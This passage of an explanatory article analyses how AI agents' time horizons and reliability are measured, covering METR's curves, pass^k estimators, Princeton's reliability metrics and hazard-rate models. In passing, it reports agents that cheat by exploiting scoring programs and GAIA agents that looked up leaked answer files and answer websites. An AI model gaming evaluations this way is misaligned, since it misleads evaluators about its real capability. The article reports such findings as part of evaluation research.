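| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The correction lowers the four 50% horizons from between 8.4 and 12 hours to between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. Much of the disagreement between the curves seems to come from differences in how they respond to errors in task length. The shared slope hardly changes, presumably because errors at one end of the suite can't flatten a single agent's curve.

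The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as he thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. For the 50% horizons of frontier models, he couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. He roughly estimates that 80% horizons would increase by 20%, with anything from 0% to 50% possible.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, which raises agents' horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widens the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

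The estimated rate of progress varies much less between analyses than any single horizon does. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that makes every task look 40% too short lowers every agent's horizon by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would affect it, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled testers. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

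### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Even with exact measurements of how long tasks take humans, two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. An 80% horizon can therefore mean either the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a typical task, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts across all tasks, easy and hard.

A hypothetical agent shows how much the 80% horizon on typical tasks can differ from the 80% horizon over all tasks. On typical tasks, the agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a steep slope of 2, which puts its 80% horizon at 6 hours. But tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hardest sixth are as hard for the agent as typical tasks at least 15 times longer. Averaged over all tasks, its success rate falls to 80% at about 1 hour 7 minutes. Each task still has a steep curve, but the curves are centered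 at different lengths, so their average is much flatter.

The 50% horizon is 12 hours in both senses. As long as difficulty is spread symmetrically around the typical task on the logarithmic scale, easier tasks exactly offset harder ones at a 50% success rate. At other thresholds they don't cancel, so the two senses give different horizons, and the gap widens as the threshold approaches 0% or 100%. Task heterogeneity, the variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length, therefore affects 80% horizons far more than 50% horizons.

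Jonas Moss made this criticism in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories (and 80% horizons are an order of magnitude off)*. He used an item-response model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which shifted 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. That is several times the effect of any of Barry's alternative curves, though part of the shift depends on which question the horizon is meant to answer. Someone who gives an agent varied jobs needs the average over all tasks. Neither version of the horizon is much use to someone with one kind of job, because that job may be far easier or harder than its length suggests.

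Repeated runs confirm that an agent's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by agent and task and measured how often a group was unanimous, meaning that every run succeeded or every run failed. If METR's type of curve gave the correct success rate for each task and runs were independent, about 60% of groups would be unanimous. In METR's data, 83% were.

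Some unanimity is expected, because many tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a given agent. Eight independent runs, each with a 95% chance of success, will all succeed about two-thirds of the time. On tasks near the horizon, eight independent runs with a 50% chance of success would all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time, but GPT-5's runs did so on about two-thirds of these tasks.

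Extra runs of the same task therefore add less information than their number suggests. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, eight runs are worth fewer than two. The dependence also matters for pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed, which can't be worked out from an average success rate alone.

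### Replacing the straight line with a spline

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to avoid assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 AI systems share the same spline and slope, so data from every system help determine the spline's shape.

Their fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarity between tasks in the same family and correlation between runs. It finds a horizon by averaging the success rate over the range of difficulties that tasks of a given length can have, so the horizon reflects all tasks, easy and hard, rather than a typical task.

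Both versions predicted unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures, including those that test 50% and 80% horizons directly. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, within the 2-to-30-minute range where difficulty hardly rises. For some of those systems, the 50% horizon moved outside METR's published confidence interval. But for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the three fitted curves nearly coincide.

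A horizon that falls in a flat stretch of the success curve is hard to estimate precisely at any threshold. If success on 5-minute tasks is almost the same as on 25-minute tasks, a change of a few percentage points can move the horizon from 5 minutes to 25. As agents improve, their 50% horizons leave this stretch before their 80% horizons do. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had 50% horizons of several hours, but their 80% horizons of 26 and 27 minutes were still just inside it.

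METR's chart may track general ability better than it tracks time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the model's own horizons do. If the chart does track ability, its upward trend would be a sound measure of progress even where its values in hours are wrong.

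One proposed chart avoids choosing a success threshold. It has a line for each of several task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing how the success rate has changed with newer models. A reader whose jobs take an hour can look at the one-hour line. Where two lines run close together, as those for 4 and 15 minutes do, the time a task takes a person is a weak predictor of whether an agent will complete it. The chart still relies on a fitted curve, but it shows where the curve is weak.

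The relation between time and difficulty may change beyond 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again or rise faster, and a straight-line formula would not show either change. For METR's newer tasks, this means that an agent whose horizon grows from one day to one week could have made a large advance or a small one.

### A few long tasks and the scoring of cheating

At the top of the range, a horizon estimate can depend heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. When Barry removed the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its 80% horizon fell by less, to about 51 minutes.

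Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. On one of the five tasks, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10% and the 80% horizon by more.

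How cheating is scored can have a still larger effect. An agent cheats when it passes a task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it assessed in June 2026, is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how runs with cheating are scored.

The range is so wide because the two higher figures lie beyond the longest tasks in the suite. An evaluator can locate a 50% horizon only if the agent fails a good share of the longest tasks. If a change in scoring turns many of those failures into successes, or removes them from the data, the curve no longer falls to 50% within the suite's range of task lengths. The horizon then depends on extending the formula past its last data point, and 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest task in TH1.1. An 80% horizon of a few hours would have many tasks on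 either side of it, so rescoring the long tasks should move it much less. But each run on a short task that a reviewer changes to a failure for cheating would flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

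## Repeated runs of the same task

Two agents can have the same 80% success rate on a set of 100 tasks, and the same success curve, but fail in different ways. A steady agent solves the same 80 tasks every time and never solves the other 20. An erratic agent solves each of the 100 tasks in 80% of its runs, and nobody can tell in advance which runs will fail.

To tell the two apart, evaluators run each task several times and compute pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. If runs are independent and the agent solves a task with probability p, then for that task

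pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. The steady agent has a p of 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on the other 20, so both measures stay at 80% for every k. The erratic agent has a p of 0.8 on every task, so its pass^4 is 0.8^4, or 41%.

| Number of runs (k) | Steady agent, both measures | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
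| 2 | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |

The two agents are equally useful if each task comes up once and nobody checks the result, since both average 20 failures per 100 tasks. The steady agent is more useful to someone who can find out which 20 tasks it can't do and give those to a person, while the erratic agent is more useful to someone who can recognise failures and retry.

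Consistency matters most when an agent handles the same kind of task repeatedly. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests for an airline or a shop. Such a company wants identical requests to get identical answers. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) likewise contrasts benchmarks that measure success on a single attempt with real use, which requires consistent success over many attempts.

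### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows p exactly, so an evaluator has to estimate pass^k from c successes in n runs. The unbiased estimate for one task is

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "c choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of c. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives this as the usual estimator and credits the measure to Yao and colleagues. It needs at least k runs, and it assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

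Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, its true pass^4 is 41%. Over many experiments of five runs each, the observed success rate raised to the fourth power averages 52%. The unbiased formula gives 1 when all five runs succeed, 1/5 when four do and 0 otherwise. Five successes occur 33% of the time and four occur 41% of the time, so the formula's average is 0.33 + 0.41/5, or 41%.

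Over a whole benchmark, pass^2 equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of p between tasks. The steady agent's p varies as much as an 80% average allows, and the erratic agent's p doesn't vary at all. Zhao, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) use this kind of gap, between pass^k and the k-th power of the average, to detect hidden differences in difficulty.

### Four parts of reliability

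The broadest study of repeated runs comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took these four dimensions from industries in which failures can kill people:

- **Consistency:** the aviation software standard DO-178C requires flight-critical programs to behave deterministically.
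- **Robustness:** another aviation standard, DO-160, tests equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning.
- **Predictability:** nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each.
- **Safety:** aircraft certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't think this definition fits agents yet, because people disagree about what counts as a failure and nobody can list in advance the requests, websites and tools an agent will encounter. They therefore measure behaviour in ways that allow agents to be compared, but don't claim to estimate how often an agent will fail in use. Their experiments are also far too small to show that an agent meets failure limits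 like those used in aviation. Even if an agent passed all 130 runs on one of their benchmarks, and the runs were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One is GAIA, in which agents answer 165 questions by browsing the web, running code and reading files. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, limited to 26 tasks that earlier researchers had verified. Each agent did every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. The remaining variation came from things like rounding errors and server load. They caution that the best accuracy may need a higher temperature, at which agents could be less consistent than these results suggest.

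For further runs, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five new versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing. The researchers also changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. In another set of runs, software introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

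They calculated twelve metrics from these runs. Each is between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The table gives all twelve on the verified τ-bench tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The values come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Metric | What a high value means | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
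|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Trajectory, mix | Runs use similar kinds of action | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Trajectory, order | Runs take actions in a similar order | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Resource consistency | Runs have similar costs and durations | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 1.000 | 1.000 |
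| Environment robustness | Accuracy holds up when formats change | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy holds up when requests are reworded | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | Confidence matches the success rate | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes (0.5 is chance) | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result | 0.695 | 0.844 |
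| Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm | Rule violations are mild | 0.375 | 0.400 |

Accuracy, the share of runs that succeed, was 60.3% for GPT-5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-5.5. Each robustness metric is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. It excludes safety because averaging could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. The overall score is 0.81 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5.

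### How consistent the agents were

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The steady agent would score 1. The erratic agent would score 0.36 in the long run, but about 0.49 on average with only five runs per task, because small samples are often unanimous by chance.

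The metric scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. Among the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an accuracy of 50.3%. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Some of the small models' consistency may also come from tasks they always fail.

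Combining consistency with accuracy gives a more practical figure. With five runs per task and an outcome consistency of C, the estimated probability that one run succeeds and a second run of the same task fails is 5(1 − C)/16. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench this is about 5%, and dividing by the accuracy gives the chance that a second run fails after a success, about 7%. For GPT-5.2 it is about 11%. (These estimates assume that accuracy and consistency come from the same runs.)

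GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives a combined consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA, where its accuracy was 62.8%, and 0.84 on τ-bench. In the tracker's table, the row that matches GPT-5.5's averages has an outcome consistency of 0.71 over both benchmarks, which implies about 0.59 on GAIA. These figures imply that after a success on GAIA, a second run would fail about 20% of the time. The model may not be the only cause, since GAIA agents use the live web and can get different pages in different runs.

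Agents also chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. All 15 agents score higher for consistency in the mix of actions than in their order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when" and attribute to unstable planning. The two metrics make such a gap likely, though, because runs with the same actions in the same order must also have the same mix, while runs with the same mix can differ in order. The variation still makes an agent's work harder to audit, because two correct runs may need separate review.

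### Small gains in reliability over 24 months

In the Princeton study, overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. According to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

The overall score is a rather crude measure for this comparison. Eight of the 15 agents have a fault robustness of 1.00, so that part of their score can't rise. The Brier score depends partly on accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is right 79.5% of the time and reports 79.5% confidence on every task scores 0.837, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. GPT-5.5's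 0.844 is barely higher. GPT-5.2's 0.695 is lower than the 0.761 it would have got by always reporting its average success rate.

The differences between individual models are also uncertain. On τ-bench, outcome consistency rises by 0.034 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but with only 26 tasks, it would rise by 0.037 if a single task went from three successful runs out of five to all five. The evidence for persistent inconsistency comes mainly from the pattern across many models and from GAIA, which has over six times as many tasks.

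Calibration improved more clearly. Older models were often highly confident in work that was wrong, while newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, report confidence much closer to their actual success rates. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated on average and still give no warning of a particular failure. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker succeeds 80% of the time, yet its discrimination score is 0.54, hardly better than chance. Sending its least confident answers to a human reviewer would catch few more errors than sending answers picked at random. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and, for some of the latest models, got worse.

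Rewording a request still affects how often agents succeed. Prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 in the tracker, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes when GPT-4o rewrote the requests. Most of the best models handled rewording well on τ-bench, where the available tools leave few ways to act on a request. Several models did markedly worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the request can lead an agent to run a different web search.

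However, the reworded requests were not always equivalent to the originals. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o's rewrite names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. Other rewrites may have made requests harder to understand. The metric therefore mixes sensitivity to wording with changes in difficulty.

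The agents' near-perfect scores for handling tool faults may also be misleading. In the published pseudocode, after the software plants a fault, it automatically retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time. If the experiment ran as written, an agent therefore saw an error in only about 2% of its tool calls, rather than in the 20% where faults were planted. Other benchmarks have harder tests of recovery from planted faults.

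### Mistakes in the metric and the tasks

Rabanser and colleagues corrected their consistency calculation after publishing a preprint. The old formula divided the variance of a task's runs by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which for K runs is K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 whenever the runs disagreed, so the formula gave −0.25, which the software replaced with 0.

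Tasks with four successes in five and tasks with three in five therefore both scored 0, and the metric was just the share of tasks with unanimous results. Four readers noticed the error independently. The corrected formula divides the variance of the runs themselves by 0.25, the largest variance that any success rate allows, and subtracts the result from 1, which simplifies to (2p̂ − 1)². The divisor had to change because the variance of the runs is exactly p̂(1 − p̂), so with the old divisor every task without unanimous runs would still have scored 0.

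In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 verified ones and found that accuracy was much higher on the verified set. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent, with the largest gain in calibration. A wrong answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and reports high confidence.

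Consistency did not reliably improve on the verified tasks. If an agent gives the same correct answer in five runs of a faulty task and is marked wrong each time, it counts as perfectly consistent. Such a task adds nothing to pass^k at any k, so faulty tasks can lower pass^k while leaving outcome consistency unchanged or even raising it.

The researchers found that agents could look up the answers to GAIA tasks. The folder that held each task's input also contained a file with the correct answer, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The tracker describes fixes for all three problems. An agent that looks up the answer will appear both accurate and consistent, so the leaks could have inflated both measures. The researchers also found that agents failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software package was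 missing, which would have lowered accuracy but raised consistency.

### Whether capable agents need a separate reliability score

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, since one may fail the same tasks on every run while the other fails different tasks each time. Developers can debug or block a fixed set of failures, but not one that keeps changing. Greater capability could eventually make a separate reliability score unnecessary, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can safely report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for perfect accuracy, but they note that current agents are far from it and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

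The reply is sound for the accuracies in the study, where no agent exceeds 80% over the two benchmarks. But as accuracy rises, repeated runs can reveal less inconsistency, and this limit matters well before accuracy reaches 100%. For an agent with average success rate A and independent runs, pass^4 must lie between A^4 and A. That range is 41% to 80% at 80% accuracy, 81% to 95% at 95%, and only 96% to 99% at 99%.

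Robustness is a better reason to keep separate measures. An agent that is highly accurate on one wording of a task can still fail completely on another wording, or after a database changes its format. Rabanser and colleagues also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming agent is more useful if it offers different ideas each time, and they suggest leaving out metrics that conflict with an agent's purpose.

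### Time horizons when four runs must all succeed

Neither benchmark in the Princeton study orders tasks by how long they take people, so the study provides little information about task length. METR's data does order tasks this way, and it includes repeated runs, so it can be used to calculate a horizon based on pass^k. In an October 2026 preprint, *The reliability gap*, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría fitted curves to the probability that four runs of a task all succeed. Zhao reports that the task length at which this probability is 50% was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1 (geometric means over models). An agent with a 4-hour 50% horizon would have a four-out-of-four horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes.

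That drop is much smaller than independent failures would cause. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for an agent, it would have a 50% chance of four successes in a row at the length where a single run succeeds 84% of the time. On METR's curve, that length is about one-fifth of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and about one-sixteenth if the slope is 0.6. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the single-run and four-run horizons would be equal. Merlet Echavarría's ratio puts METR's agents closer to this second case, which is consistent with the many sets in the same data in which every run succeeded or every run failed.

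Requiring four successes out of four at the 50% threshold is also less strict than requiring an average success rate of 80%. The 80% requirement shortens the horizons of METR's agents by a factor of roughly 4 to 11. At the four-out-of-four horizon, a single run fails about 30% of the time if the slope is 1 and about 38% if it is 0.6. The 80% horizon is therefore a better starting point for someone who needs few failures on varied tasks.

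In a model Zhao uses, requiring four successes instead of one shifts the whole success curve towards shorter tasks without changing its shape, so the horizon shrinks by the same factor at every threshold. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would fall from 27 minutes to about 12. Making up the difference would take a little over one doubling of the time horizon, or about nine months if horizons double every seven months and agents don't become more or less consistent as they improve.

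The ratio comes from a single-author preprint, and it is an average, so it could differ widely between models. It would also be too small if runs that METR launched together tended to succeed or fail together, for example because they shared a slow server. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear sign of this. But in simulations with an extra correlation of 0.1 between runs in a batch, the test detected the problem at most 13% of the time. Zhao uses repeated runs to infer whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task, and the same uncertainty affects that inference.

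## Whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on

An agent that fails half of all ten-hour tasks might fail mostly near the start, by misreading the request. It might run the same risk throughout, or it might do well for hours and then lose track of the task. These patterns differ in how the hazard rate changes during the task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far, where length is again the time a skilled human would need. At a hazard rate of 1% per minute, an agent that has completed the first half hour of a task without failing has a 1% chance of failing in the next minute.

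METR's data show whether each finished run passed, but not when the agent went wrong. Analysts therefore infer the hazard rate from how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but the long tasks are not the same tasks as the short ones.

### Why early risk matters most at high thresholds

Let H(t) be the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up from the start of a task to length t. The success curve is then

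S(t) = e^(−H(t))

and the horizon at a success threshold p is the length at which H reaches −ln p. That is 0.69 at 50%, 0.22 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. An agent therefore reaches its 99% horizon after less than a sixtieth of the risk that brings it to its 50% horizon, so the 99% horizon depends almost entirely on what happens in the first few minutes.

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of ten hours. The first agent's risk of failure is spread evenly over that time, which gives it an 80% horizon of 193 minutes and a 99% horizon of 9 minutes. The second has the same total risk, but a tenth of it falls in the first minute, because the agent sometimes misreads the request, and the rest is spread evenly. Its 80% horizon is still 149 minutes, but its 99% horizon is only 9 seconds.

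### Ord's half-life

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. Toby Ord proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and it gives an exponential success curve:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the failure rate stays constant during a task, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task therefore has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, even if the longer task is just two days of similar work.

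Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The risk doesn't depend on how finely the task is divided, so one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks. If his model is right, it also suggests that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, since otherwise one failed subtask would not fail the whole task.

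The horizon at success rate p equals the horizon at success rate q multiplied by ln(p)/ln(q). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third as long as the 50% horizon (0.322 times), the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, so the 99.9% horizon is about a 700th of the 50% one. Ord calculates that, with a doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon. The lag is about four years at 99%, and each further nine adds two more.

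Ord's evidence for a constant failure rate was fairly informal. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents, and they fitted better than METR's curves for some agents and worse for others. Since the two kinds of curve fitted about equally well overall, he preferred the exponential, which has one adjustable number instead of two. He called the results suggestive and asked for a proper statistical comparison.

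Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in his data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15, which is close given the noise. Later agents fit less well. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, for example, is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, while a constant hazard predicts about a third.

People didn't fit the constant-hazard model even in 2025. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also gave another explanation, that the human curve averages people of different ability. Even if each person has a constant hazard, the average falls more slowly than an exponential, because the ablest people account for most of the successes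 on long tasks. Ord added in a footnote that a mix of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

### Hamilton's refit

Hamilton (2026) doubted that hazards are ever constant. He started from Peto's paradox in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors. He wanted to know whether agents show anything similar, and refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall:

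S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

Here h is the 50% horizon and κ (kappa) is the shape. When κ is 1, the formula is Ord's exponential. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate after one hour.

Hamilton estimated a shape parameter below 1 for every AI model he fitted. The leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, while METR's human testers were at about 0.37, which would mean their hazard falls much faster. He interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to survive the first few minutes seldom fail later, while models keep a higher background risk throughout. Better models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value. In a February update, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had overall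 hazards similar to the human testers', but the difference in shape remained.

Hamilton was cautious about this result because the two parameters of a Weibull fit are correlated. Weak models also fail almost immediately, so their data provide little information about shape. The Weibull fit no better than METR's log-logistic. It did better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others, and an analysis that pooled the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. He estimated that telling the two apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

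These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was persuaded because the Weibull curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The curve's better fit alone didn't persuade him, because a Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

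For the same 50% horizon, a lower shape means more success on tasks longer than that horizon and less on shorter ones. If a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of ten hours, with shapes of 0.37 and 0.6 respectively, the person succeeds on 14% of 160-hour tasks and the agent on 3%. But the formula gives the agent a 99% horizon of about half a minute and the person one of only 0.4 seconds. No one could set a task that short, which shows how far a 99% horizon lies from the data.

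The Weibull shape also determines how far the hazard rate must fall for horizons to double. With a shape of 0.6, cutting the hazard rate by about a third at every point in a task doubles the horizons at all success thresholds, and halving it makes them 3.2 times longer. Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that if horizons at every threshold double every seven months, the hazard rate must be halving every seven months, whatever the curve, but this is true only if the hazard rate is constant throughout a task.

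Ord expected Opus 4.5's shape parameter to be closer to the human value, because the model had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% one. But Hamilton's estimate put it among the other models. Ord suspects this is noise, since there is little data on any individual model.

### Four curves with the same 50% horizon

The table compares four success curves, all with a 50% horizon of 600 minutes.

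| Success curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 193 minutes | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.8 | 145 minutes | 3 minutes | 12% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 106 minutes | 2 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, shape 0.65 | 105 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 18% |

The 80% horizons differ by less than a factor of two, while the 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost ten. METR's log-logistic curve also has a falling hazard whenever its slope is 1 or less, so Hamilton mainly drew attention to a property that METR's model could already have.

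A Weibull curve needs a shape of about 0.65, rather than 0.8, to match a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 at the 80% success level. Its 99% horizon is then less than half as long. When both curves are fitted to METR's data, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

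The choice of curve has less effect on how models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares an exponential curve with METR's on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves gave closely matching rankings, and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats METR's curve as a convenient summary, not as an explanation of how a model's reasoning fails.

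### How mixed tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Hamilton and Ord interpret the falling failure-rate curve as evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao objects that the curve can't show this, because it would also fall if the failure rate were constant within each task but differed between tasks.

To see why, suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a constant 2% risk of failure in each hour, and that the other half are hard, with a constant 50% risk.

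| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 50% | 74% | 26% |
| 2 hours | 96% | 25% | 61% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 92% | 6% | 49% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 85% | 0.4% | 43% | 2% |

The agent's risk of failure on a given task never falls as the task goes on, although its average hazard rate across tasks falls from 26% in the first hour to 2% in the eighth. The average falls because hardly any of the agent's successes on eight-hour tasks come from hard tasks, so the average there reflects the low risk of the easy ones. Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord anticipated it in a footnote.

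As Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, real tasks do seem to differ in this way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that, across 10,664 runs, success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, as it would if the hazard were constant. But the rate of decline varied with the type of task almost as much as with the model. The decline was steepest in a cipher task, where one wrong edit ruined every later step.

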